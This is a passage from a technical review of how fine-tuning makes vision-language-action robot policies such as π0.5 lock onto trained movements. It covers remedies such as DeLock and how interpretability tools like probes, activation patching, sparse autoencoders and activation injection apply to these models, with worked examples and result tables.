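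The benchmark's other results need a correction. It also rewords instructions and sets new tasks, but Chen and colleagues found that the released code read each instruction from a file name. In these two tests the policy therefore received the original instruction while the simulator checked for the new goal. The displacement test was unaffected, since its instructions don't change. Chen and colleagues fixed the fault and tested π0.5 again, with 500 attempts for each figure:

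| Suite | As trained | Reworded instruction | Objects look different | Positions swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

The 34 per cent for swapped positions on LIBERO-Goal is close to Zhou and colleagues' 38 per cent. GR00T N1.7 scored at most 2 per cent on any suite after a swap. Both models usually cope with changes that leave the practised movement correct, but often fail when the task needs a different movement. A single robustness score that averages over both kinds of change can hide lock-in.

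Language can affect what π0.5 does even when it leads the arm to the wrong trained movement. Chen and colleagues labelled 381 of the model's rollouts under targeted changes and found that 69 per cent followed a familiar behaviour, sometimes a trained task other than the one that belonged to the scene. Fei and colleagues concluded from their own tests that models tend to ignore language, which is too strong for π0.5.

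### Lock-in on a physical robot

In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of fine-tuning π0.5 on a single task. They distinguish concept lock-in, where the policy keeps to the object it was trained on, from spatial lock-in, where it keeps to the location it was trained on. Four of their eight tasks ran in simulation, with 100 demonstrations each, and four ran on a physical Franka arm, with 80 each. Seven tasks tested new instructions, and the other changed only the object's position.

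Huang and colleagues think the problem is that the vision encoder, which the standard LoRA recipe trains in full, drifts away from what it learned in pre-training. After thousands of training steps on recordings in which only the bread matters, the encoder's output may no longer distinguish an apple from a carrot, and later layers can't recover that distinction. As evidence, they show attention maps for a policy that had learned to stack a blue block on a green one. When the instruction reversed the colours, the attention stayed on the blue block. They did not measure the drift itself.

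Their remedy, DeLock, has two parts. During training, it adds a penalty for moving the encoder's weights θ away from their pre-trained values:

L = L_BC + λ ‖θ − θ_pre‖²

Here L_BC is the ordinary imitation loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the robot runs, the program computes the action expert's velocity twice at each refinement step, once with the trained instruction (v_old) and once with the new one (v_new), and exaggerates the difference:

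v = v_old + w (v_new − v_old)

Suppose positive numbers move the hand towards the right cup. The trained instruction gives 1.0, and "left cup" gives 0.7, which still moves the hand towards the right cup. With w = 6, the result is 1.0 + 6 × (0.7 − 1.0) = −0.8, and the hand goes left.

The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded with instructions that weren't in the demonstrations. RETAIN, the comparison method, averages the fine-tuned weights with the pre-trained ones.

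| New instruction (trained version) | RETAIN | Penalty only | Guidance only | Frozen encoder, guidance | DeLock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue mug (green), simulated | 0 | 17 | 9 | 16 | 19 |
| Green block on blue (blue on green), physical | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Apple or carrot (bread), physical | 3 | 15 | 2 | 13 | 17 |
| Upper microwave (lower), simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Right plate (left), simulated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
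| Left cup (right), physical | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Door with apple label (banana), physical | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 |

Across the four physical tasks, RETAIN succeeded in 71 of 80 trials with the instructions used in training, but in only 12 of 80 with new ones. A team that tested only the training instructions would have thought the policy was excellent. DeLock succeeded in 76 trials with the training instructions and 63 with new ones.

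The penalty alone was enough for new objects, but new places always required the guidance too. On the physical robot, guidance without the penalty succeeded in only 9 of 80 trials. Freezing the encoder did better, with 39 successes, but not as well as letting it change a little. The penalty also made the policy less brittle. When a moka pot was in an unfamiliar spot, the policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the penalty and 4 of 20 without it.

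The improvement over RETAIN is far too large to be chance, even with 20 attempts per task. It's harder to tell how much DeLock gains over ordinary fine-tuning, which has no separate row in the results. The guidance also works only if it is given the trained instruction and a meaningful new one. When Huang and colleagues asked for the "write plate" instead of the "right plate", the arm went back to the left plate.

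### How the representations change

If encoder drift were the whole story, one might expect fine-tuning to change π0.5's representation of images most. Shi and colleagues found larger changes in its representation of text. They compared the original vision-language model, the pre-trained VLA and the VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO. They ran the same images and sentences through each, averaged the activations over the image tokens, the text tokens or both, and measured similarity layer by layer with centred kernel alignment:

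CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y each hold the activations from one checkpoint, with one row per example and the average subtracted from each column. A value of 1 means the examples have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both checkpoints. Lower values mean training has reorganised the activations. In π0.5, the text activations changed most. In OpenVLA, the text activations stayed largely intact, while the visual and combined activations changed.

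This result doesn't refute the lock-in diagnosis. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on many tasks and measured the backbone's layers, which come after the encoder. Text and image tokens exchange information in those layers, so a change in the encoder might show up in the text activations too. CKA also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones, and Shi and colleagues ran no baseline with random features. But their result means a team can't assume the encoder is the only part of π0.5 worth protecting.

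Another of their experiments explains why damaged vision could affect how a policy follows instructions. They blocked attention between groups of tokens and measured success rates on the four LIBERO suites. π0.5 normally averaged 97 per cent. Its success rate fell to 1 per cent when the action tokens could not attend to the image tokens, but only to 83 per cent when they could not attend to the text tokens. Blocking attention between image and text tokens inside the backbone reduced it to 40 per cent. Much of the instruction's influence on the robot's actions therefore seems to pass through image tokens that already contain information from the text. OpenVLA, by contrast, fell from 70.5 per cent to zero when its action tokens could not attend to the text.

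Shi and colleagues also painted over the target object in the camera images, which lowered π0.5's average success by 76 points. So the policy does use the object's appearance in the images, and its failures after a swap can't all come from moving to a memorised spot regardless of what the images show.

### Other remedies and their costs

The most direct protection against forgetting is to keep training on the original data alongside the new demonstrations. If half of each batch is old data, training takes twice as many steps to go through the new demonstrations the same number of times. A customer who has only the weights may not have the old data, and would have to substitute an open dataset. Fei and colleagues credit varied data and co-training for the robustness of π0 and a variant, π0-fast. Their results only partly support this, since π0 was among the worst models when the arm's starting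 pose changed.

A developer can also use a stop-gradient to keep action gradients from reaching the backbone. Normally the error in the predicted actions passes back through the action expert and changes the backbone's weights. A stop-gradient blocks this path, so the backbone changes only in response to other losses, such as the loss for predicting the next subtask as text. A team whose recordings contain only movements has no other loss to train on, so for that team a stop-gradient has the same effect as freezing the backbone. Freezing lowered π0.5's score on LIBERO-Spatial by 23 points.

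Penalties such as DeLock's need no additional data, but the program has to keep a copy of the old weights. A copy of the 415 million weights in π0's encoder takes about 1.7 GB at four bytes each. Developers also have to choose λ. The encoder drifts if λ is too small and is effectively frozen if it is too large. Developers can instead penalise changes in the activations, which leaves the weights freer to move but requires running the old model alongside the new one during training.

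Counterfactual labels address the shortcut by changing the training data. CAST, a method by Glossop and colleagues that Chen and colleagues summarise, keeps a recorded scene and gives it a new instruction with new actions to match. Correct actions that no operator recorded are difficult to produce. Chen and colleagues instead keep the instruction and change the scene. In simulation, they mirror a scene, replay the mirrored movement and keep the recording if it succeeds. They then train on the original and mirrored recordings in the same update. Average success after a position swap rose from 36 to 59 per cent, with the language layers frozen in both cases.

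Badly chosen counterparts can make a policy worse. On LIBERO-Object, mirroring scenes from front to back produced images that looked much like the originals but required different movements, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. The policy also learns only the distinctions that the new data contains. Every instruction in LIBERO-Spatial mentions the bowl, and the retrained policy still picked up the bowl when told to move something else.

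### Fine-tuning or narrow data?

These failures may not be losses. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO test models after fine-tuning but not the same models before it, so a low score could mean that π0 lost the ability to handle a moved camera or that it never had that ability in that simulator. π0 also scored zero on the UR5e assembly tasks before fine-tuning, so it had no skill at those tasks to lose.

*Breaking Lock-In* comes closer to a comparison, because it includes a version of π0.5 that its developers trained on the broad DROID collection. Without any of the 80 narrow demonstrations, this version followed the new instructions for blocks and for food 18 times out of 20 each. A broadly trained π0.5 can therefore tell these objects apart, so narrow fine-tuning probably did destroy some ability. However, this version picked the correct cup only 11 times out of 20 when told "left" and 8 out of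 20 when told "right", about what guessing would give. It never opened the correct labelled door, so on the cup and door tasks the model may have had little ability to lose.

The evidence against the training method comes from comparing results with and without the penalty. On the physical robot, adding the penalty raised successes with new instructions from 9 to 63 out of 80. The demonstrations and guidance were the same in both cases, so the narrow data can't explain the difference. Limiting which weights change is not a general solution, though. When Chen and colleagues froze π0.5's language layers, the model averaged 36 per cent after position swaps, compared with 27 per cent for the fully fine-tuned release, but 21 per cent on new tasks, compared with 26 per cent. The two models also differed in other details of their training.

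The data matters at least as much. Chen and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations on a physical UR5e arm in a single layout, and another 400 across four layouts that required different reaches for the same instruction. With objects in positions that neither set contained, the policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the policy trained on four succeeded in 30. Training on matched pairs raised the 30 to 35. Success in the familiar layout fell only from 40 to 37. In simulation, by contrast, even training on all of the original LIBERO demonstrations instead of a quarter of them left success at least 34 points lower on swapped positions and new tasks than on the trained tasks.

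Narrow data makes the shortcut possible, and unrestrained fine-tuning makes the policy more likely to learn it. For a team with a fixed recording budget, varying the layout is the easier place to start, since the operator only has to rearrange the table between recordings. A penalty on the encoder is more useful when the team already has recordings and can't make more.

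## What it means to understand a robot policy

Swapping two plates or rewording an instruction can reveal that a fine-tuned policy reaches for the wrong object, but these tests don't show which part of the policy's computation caused the error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) judge that methods for interpreting these models fall far short of what engineers can do with a classical robot's explicit models. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs, and most come from research on language models.

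### Four claims about one policy

An engineer who calls a policy interpretable may mean any of four things: an observer can read some information from its activations, the policy uses that information to choose its movements, a person can understand the resulting description, or the description predicts what the policy will do in new situations. There can be strong evidence for one of these claims even when another is false.

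*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a case of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO and varied the type of instruction, for example by leaving it empty or putting "do not" in front of it. A simple classifier could identify the instruction type from the backbone's activations with 99.3 per cent accuracy. Yet when the instruction began with "do not", the arm still completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts (97 per cent), compared with 87 per cent in the ordinary condition.

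So an observer can read the type of instruction from the activations, but it is harder to tell whether the policy uses that information. In the current version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, an empty instruction cuts π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent, which shows that the policy does use the instruction. An earlier version had concluded that the model reads language but doesn't use it, because success stayed about the same with an empty instruction. But even though the policy uses the instruction, the word "not" doesn't make it hold still. A claim that a policy uses information therefore has to specify both the information and the movement it should affect.

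An accurate description of a robot policy that most people could follow can still mislead them. For example, a supervisor who reads that "this direction in the activations separates prohibitions from commands" could think that the robot will obey a prohibition. A complete list of π0.5's weights determines how the policy responds to any input, but nobody can follow it.

Testing whether a description predicts a policy's behavior requires situations that played no part in forming the description. An engineer who knew only the classifier's accuracy might expect the arm to stay still after "do not", but would have been wrong in 29 of 30 attempts. The description "the arm does whatever the scene suggests" fits those 30 attempts, but it does not fit the collapse in performance when the instruction is empty.

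A prediction can also be useful without an explanation. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla used signals from π0.5's action expert to predict failures on LIBERO. The strongest signal was the confidence of a classifier for the direction of movement. An operator could use such a signal to stop the arm without knowing why the attempt was going wrong. *Embodied Interpretability* tries to connect the image features a policy uses with predictions about how it will perform. It masks parts of the camera image, measures how much the predicted action changes, and calculates how much of the influence comes from features irrelevant to the task. A policy that depends heavily on the tablecloth, for example, would be a poor choice for a room with a different one.

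### Probes

The classifier in the "do not" case is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the vector of activations, and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (2, 1) when the instruction names the soup and (−1, 1) when it names the milk. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5 gives 1.5 for the soup and −1.5 for the milk, so the sign shows which item the instruction names.

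A probe can find far more meaningless patterns in a real layer. With 2,048 activations per token, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any set of 2,049 examples into two groups, even randomly assigned ones, so it has to be judged on new examples. High accuracy on new examples can also mislead. In three of the four LIBERO suites, the scene alone identifies the task, so a probe could identify the task from image information even if the activations contained no information about the instruction. To show that they do contain it, a researcher has to keep the scene fixed and change the instruction.

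A probe shows that information is available, not that later layers use it. One way to test use is to remove the probe's direction from the activations while the policy runs:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

In the example, both (2, 1) and (−1, 1) become (0, 1), so later layers can no longer distinguish soup from milk at this point. Grant and colleagues fitted probes that explained 97 to 98 per cent of the variance in π0.5's actions. When they removed the probes' directions, rollouts failed, which supports the claim that the policy depends on those directions. But this evidence is not specific, because many kinds of damage stop a policy from working. For example, when the researchers overwrote two layers of the action expert with random vectors of normal length, success on LIBERO-Object fell from 92 per cent to zero.

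### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

Activation patching makes a more specific change. The researcher runs the policy on a clean input and a corrupted one, for instance with "left" changed to "right" in the instruction. They then repeat the corrupted run but replace the activations at one layer with those from the clean run. Wulff and Cangelosi write the effect as

effect(ℓ) = M(a_ℓ ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt)

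where ℓ is the layer and M is any single number that measures the output. They use the flow-matching loss for M, so a negative effect means that the clean activations brought the prediction closer to the recorded movement.

Suppose the layer computes a single number a, which is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. The later layers turn a into a loss of 5 + 2a − a², so the corrupted run has a loss of 5. Patching in the clean value changes the loss to 5 + 6 − 9 = 2, an effect of −3. The layer therefore carries information about the changed word that affects the action, at least for this pair of inputs.

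Patching can also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. When Grant and colleagues copied activations from one task into another, the copied activations at one layer of the action expert were about two and a half times as far from the centre of the normal range as ordinary ones. Random vectors at least as far away did not make the arm perform the other task, so distance alone doesn't explain why the copied activations did. Without such a control, a researcher can't tell whether the movement changed because of the patch's content or because of the disturbance. A patch with no effect is also ambiguous, since another layer may carry the same information.

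Patching is slow because every layer and token needs its own run. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers and 50 action tokens, which makes 900 places to patch. For 10,000 recorded moments, that is nine million extra forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass per moment, or 30,000 passes in total. It uses the gradient ∇M, which gives the slope of the output measure with respect to each activation in the corrupted run:

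effect(ℓ) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∇M

In the example, the slope of 5 + 2a − a² at a = 0 is 2, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = +6, but the true effect was −3. The loss rises at first and then falls, and the gradient at a = 0 reflects only the rise. If the clean value had been 0.1, the estimate would have been 0.2 and the true effect 0.19. Attribution patching is therefore reliable when the change is small or the curve is nearly straight, but a researcher can't tell from the estimate alone whether either is true for a given layer.

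### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Probes and patches start from something that the researcher has already thought of, such as the word "left". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without labels. Reading individual activations one by one seldom works, because a network can represent more features than it has activations by letting them overlap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this superposition and presents SAEs as a way to separate the features again. The version that Grant and colleagues trained computes

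z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Wᵀz + b

Each row of W is the direction of one feature. The first formula scores every feature and sets all but the k highest scores to zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the remaining features, and training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ. For π0.5's action expert, the SAE represents 1,024 activations as a combination of 64 features chosen from 8,192.

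If an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b = 0 and k = 1, then h = (3, 4) gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. The SAE keeps only the third feature, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. For h = (4, 3), the third feature again has the highest score, 4.8, but the reconstruction is (2.88, 3.84). This retains 92 per cent of the squared length but makes the second number larger than the first. If a later layer sends the arm left or right according to which number is larger, this reconstruction sends it the wrong way.

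The features come without names, so Grant and colleagues name a feature after a concept such as "open" if it is more active in tasks that involve opening something. They score each feature by multiplying the standardised difference in activity by the share of samples in which the feature is active. A feature that differs by two standard deviations and is active in 30 per cent of samples scores 0.6. The name is based on a correlation, and when they switched features off, they found that some represented general movements with no clear meaning in words.

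Steering tests a feature, or any other direction, by changing it while the policy runs. A researcher can add a direction v with strength α, or multiply an SAE feature's score and add only the difference back:

h′ = h + αv

h′ = h + Wᵀ(z′ − z)

Setting the third feature's score to zero in the second example changes (4, 3) to (1.12, −0.84), the part the SAE could not reconstruct. Multiplying an inactive feature's score leaves it at zero, so a researcher has to add a direction to introduce a missing concept. If the arm speeds up when α rises and slows down when α falls, the direction can control speed. This doesn't show that the policy normally controls speed this way, because a large enough addition may affect the output in a way that ordinary activations never do.

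### Where the tools stop fitting

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that researchers built interpretability tools around seven convenient properties of language models. These include a single residual stream (a running vector for each token that every layer adds to), layers that are all alike, one matrix that converts activations into words, one forward pass for each output, and a target word that anyone can check. The paper sorts vision-language-action models (VLAs) into seven types of architecture, each lacking between two and six of these properties. The tools still produce plausible numbers on VLAs, so researchers get no warning that the numbers mean something different.

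The most obvious difference is that a robot policy outputs actions instead of words. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* examines the logit lens, which applies a model's final word matrix to an earlier layer to show which word the model would choose if it stopped there. π0.5's action expert outputs a velocity, so the same method gives a list of numbers that a person can't recognise as right or wrong.

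There is also no single correct movement. When Wulff and Cangelosi changed "left" to "right" in the instruction, they still compared the prediction with the original recording, in which the arm went left, so a higher loss could mean that the policy had correctly followed the new instruction. They therefore claim only to show where language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets it correctly.

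VLAs that do produce tokens can fail when an SAE is inserted. Grant and colleagues tested SAEs in OpenVLA, which picks one of 256 levels for each of the seven components of an action. The SAEs explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance, but the policy never succeeded with an SAE at any layer except the last. If the best level scores 4.1 and the next 4.0, a small reconstruction error can reverse their order, and the model then chooses the action's remaining tokens based on the wrong one. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values, succeeded in 99.2 per cent of rollouts with an SAE. The action format is the likely cause, although the two models also differ in other ways, such as OFT's use of a wrist camera.

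Most VLAs also consist of several linked networks. π0.5's backbone represents each token with 2,048 numbers and its action expert uses 1,024, so a direction found in one has no direct counterpart in the other. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues write in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that findings about language models don't carry over easily, partly because VLAs combine transformers with diffusion heads. In GR00T N1.7, the action head's 32 layers alternate between two kinds of attention, and only every fourth layer attends to the instruction tokens. A graph of the instruction's influence by layer will rise and fall partly because of this arrangement.

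The links between networks can also stop the software from working. Researchers usually change activations through a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the program calls a certain layer. SmolVLA's program bypasses the usual layer call, so a hook placed there changes nothing. In ACT, Grant and colleagues found that their intervention left the output identical bit for bit, which someone who recorded only success rates might have mistaken for robustness.

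Repeated denoising adds a difficulty that language models don't have. π0.5 runs its action expert ten times per chunk, and a patch has to specify which of these runs it changes. The starting noise matters too. If a researcher overwrites the final layers in all ten runs with activations from another task, the velocities are fixed in advance, and the policy can't correct for a different starting point:

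final action = source action + (new noise − source noise)

Suppose the source run started at −1.0 and its ten steps added 1.6, for a final action of 0.6. A new run that starts at 0.5 and copies the same steps ends at 2.1. Grant and colleagues noticed this problem on a physical UR10e arm, where the copied movements came out weak and the gripper commands too large, and solved it by copying the starting noise as well. In a simulated check, this reproduced the source action exactly, while two fresh draws of noise gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73 for an action of length 1.03. They did not match the noise in their main simulated experiments, but there they compared the directions of actions, so the results should be less sensitive to the error than an arm that carries out the raw values.

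Finally, many effects appear only in a full rollout, where each movement changes the next camera image. An intervention that shifts every action by a millimetre looks harmless when compared with the recorded actions. At twenty actions a second, it would put the hand 10 cm off course in five seconds, unless the policy used its camera images to correct the drift. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* identifies the expense of testing in full rollouts as a main obstacle. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts for their study, which used about 10,000 hours on data-centre graphics cards and would cost $30,000 at the $3 an hour assumed for the bearing example.

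### Averaging over action tokens

Researchers often average the activations of a sentence's tokens to get one vector to analyse instead of dozens. Grant and colleagues tried this with the 50 action tokens in π0.5's expert. They trained one set of SAEs on individual tokens and another on the average. During rollouts, they replaced the activations at one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction. When they used an SAE trained on the average, all 50 positions received the same vector.

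π0.5 normally succeeded in 89.9 per cent of rollouts across the four LIBERO suites. With the token-by-token SAEs it succeeded in 81.3 per cent, and with the averaged ones in 3.3 per cent. The averaged reconstruction nevertheless explained over 95 per cent of the variance.

A likely reason is that the score measures only how well the SAE recovers the average, not the information lost in averaging. If one activation is 1, 2 and 3 at three successive tokens, the average is 2. An SAE that returns 2 gets a perfect score, but later layers receive 2, 2 and 2 instead of 1, 2 and 3. According to Grant and colleagues, π0.5 loses the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

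Not all of the other models responded this way. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over layers. X-VLA has about a billion parameters and also generates actions by flow matching.

| Model | No SAE | SAE on each token | SAE on the average | Variance missed by the token SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
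| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 0.8 |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5, action head | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 1.0 |

The last column doesn't reliably predict how much a policy's success rate falls. X-VLA's token SAEs missed less than 1 per cent of the variance but lowered its success rate by 45 points, while OpenVLA-OFT's missed 7 per cent and lowered its success rate by 15. The method of generating actions doesn't explain the differences either, since π0.5, X-VLA and SmolVLA all use flow matching. Even within π0.5, the effect depends on the layer. The policy still succeeded in 60 to 85 per cent of rollouts with averaged activations in the last four layers of its backbone, but never with averaged activations in the first thirteen.

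π0.5's action expert also collapsed with SAEs that kept 32 or 128 features instead of 64. The policy succeeded in 13 of 480 rollouts with averaged tokens and in 314 of 480 with individual tokens. Such collapses depend on overwriting the activations, though. When the researchers kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit, success with averaged SAEs rose from 0 to 73 per cent on OpenVLA-OFT and from 3 to 100 per cent on X-VLA in spot checks. They did not repeat this check on π0.5. The 3.3 per cent result shows that an averaged vector can't replace the expert's 50 tokens, but an averaged SAE might still be good enough to detect a feature.

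### A shortcut that works in one model

Attribution patching also depended on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi tested it on versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. They took 10,000 random moments from the demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways, using synonyms, more general words, opposite directions, objects absent from the scene, or no text. They used gradients to estimate the effect at each layer of the action expert, then checked the estimates by running activation patching on some of the layers.

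In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.946, so the gradient method would have led to almost the same conclusions as real patching. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors came from directional words. At four layers, the gradient method predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while real patching gave effects of roughly −0.05 to −0.35. The estimates were at least about forty times too small and had the wrong sign, much as in the example with the curved loss.

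Directional words don't fully explain this, because the correlation was still only 0.097 without them. The ranking of the effects improved somewhat, from 0.097 to 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that π0.5 responds to some changes through a threshold or saturation, which a straight-line estimate can't capture. They can't attribute this to the way its expert receives language, since the two models differ in many other ways.

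Comparing activations directly instead could have missed words that strongly affect the predicted action. In GR00T N1.7, where the gradient estimates are trustworthy, directional words had some of the largest effects on the predicted action but hardly changed the pattern of similarities that CKA measures.

A team that studies another VLA would therefore need to run real patching on a sample of layers before trusting the gradients for the rest. Even accurate patching doesn't show here whether the arm ends up at the right plate, because Wulff and Cangelosi measured errors on recorded moments and ran no rollouts. A large effect at some layer shows only that the word "left" changes the next predicted action chunk.

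## Whether the policy follows the instruction or replays a path

When a fine-tuned arm picks up the soup on request, it may have found the soup in the camera images and moved to it, or it may have moved to where the soup stood in the demonstrations, regardless of what is there now. An arm that works the second way will pick up the wrong tin when somebody rearranges the shelf.

Success rates on practised tasks can't show whether a policy follows the instruction or replays a path, because both lead the hand to the object's usual position. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by blocking the action tokens in π0.5 from attending to the instruction. In the original LIBERO scenes, the arm still reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts. When the object had been moved, the same block raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 in 200. The block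 therefore greatly changed how the policy chooses a destination, but this had almost no effect on results in the original scenes.

If the arm goes to a remembered place, either the scene or the instruction could determine which one. Suppose the policy learned to fetch soup from the left in one scene and milk from the back of the table in another. Someone then asks for the milk in the soup scene, where the milk is on the right. A policy that picks the remembered place by the scene reaches left, one that picks it by the instruction reaches to the back, and one that locates the milk reaches right.

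Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on six VLAs, using five LIBERO-Object tasks and recording where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the scene's usual place. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most attempts, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in training. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the positions of the target and another object but kept the same instruction. Five models almost always closed the gripper at the target's old position. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, or 29 by a stricter count that excludes places the arm might have reached by replaying a path from another task.

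### Injecting one task's activations into another

Activation injection is activation patching applied throughout a rollout. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations while it performed task A. They then gave the robot a different task, B, and each time the model computed a chunk, they overwrote the outputs of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with the recorded ones. The robot completed task B in only 2.6 per cent of rollouts.

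To find out what it did instead, they compared its movements with ordinary rollouts of both tasks:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

The cosine is 1 for two movements in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A rollout counts as following A if Δ is above 0.05 and as following B if it is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie, and the main measure leaves ties out:

override rate = (rollouts with Δ > 0.05) / (rollouts with Δ > 0.05 or Δ < −0.05)

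Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts are ties, 39 follow A and one follows B. The override rate excludes ties, so it is 39 out of 40, or 97.5 per cent. If we counted all 100 rollouts and checked only whether Δ is positive, the rate could be as low as 39 per cent. The table shows both rates as percentages.

| Model | Rollouts | Ties left out | All rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
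| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0 | 6.7 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also compares the hand's velocities instead of the actions, and covers fewer rollouts. Ties alone can't explain X-VLA's drop, because about a third of its rollouts were ties, which could lower its rate from 99.8 per cent to 67 but not to 53. Of the three rates above 95 per cent, only π0.5's is as high in the last column.

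The lower figures also need a baseline. When Grant and colleagues injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, 45.5 per cent of 200 rollouts leaned towards A, close to the 50 per cent expected from movements unrelated to either task. GR00T's 57.0 per cent is therefore only a little higher than disrupting the policy might produce, though the researchers ran this control only on π0.5. SmolVLA's 52.1 per cent is the average of 78.6 per cent for injections into its action expert and 25.6 per cent for injections into its backbone.

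Even the 99.6 per cent is weaker evidence of replay than it looks. Overwriting the last layers in every refinement step largely determines the movement, whatever the cameras record, so any policy of this design would follow A, including one that normally locates the named object. Also, 1,614 of the 1,968 rollouts seem to come from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. The objects for task A were still on the table, so a policy that had switched goals and then located A's object would have taken much the same path.

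The override rate seems to reflect mostly the general direction of travel, so a high rate does not mean that the arm retraces a movement step by step. In a smaller test with 54 rollouts per condition, the rate was 100 per cent with the recorded steps in their original order and still 87 per cent after the researchers shuffled them. In a comparison of whole paths that allowed for differences in speed, 91 per cent of injected rollouts on LIBERO-Goal were closer in shape to A than to B. On the longer tasks the figure was 46 per cent, based on only 24 rollouts.

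Grant and colleagues also tried weaker injections, blending the recorded activations with the live ones:

h = (1 − α) h_live + α h_A

With α at 0.25, 4 of 35 rollouts followed A, and with α at 0.5, 34 of 35 did. The live activations still respond to the scene, so this looks like better evidence that A's movement can override what the policy would otherwise do. However, the blending happens in two successive layers. If the last layer mostly passes on what it receives, about three-quarters of the final activations come from A at 0.5, and 44 per cent at 0.25. The rollouts may simply follow whichever task supplied the larger share.

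### Tests on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the injection on a UR10e arm with a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They tested injection on two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm performed the task that the injected activations came from when it was instructed to do the other.

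| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures with recorded activations, the arm also began by reaching for the toy, but it couldn't grasp the soft material and then went off course.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing. After they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong order. A displacement of about one centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

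The policy went to the displaced object when it was given the instruction for the same task without injection. This matters more for the replay question than the 50 failures do, because in those trials the researchers copied the starting noise along with the activations, so the arm in effect replayed a recorded movement and couldn't respond to the object's new position. The 50 trials show that the injected activations contain a movement to a particular place and no instruction to look for the toy. They don't show that the policy ignores the object's position when it runs normally, and the uninjected trials suggest that it doesn't at this distance.

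How far an object is moved matters because vision might correct a remembered movement by a few centimetres but not redirect it across the table. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO-Goal to new positions and left the old places empty. π0.5 reached every target moved less than 20 cm, 55 per cent of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24 per cent of those moved further. π0 reached 42.5 per cent of the targets moved less than 20 cm and none of the others. The toy and blocks on the UR10e were all moved less than 20 cm, the range in which π0.5 never missed in simulation. A policy that heads for the usual place and adjusts when the object comes into the wrist camera's view could pass the UR10e test and still fail after a larger move.

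### Empty instructions

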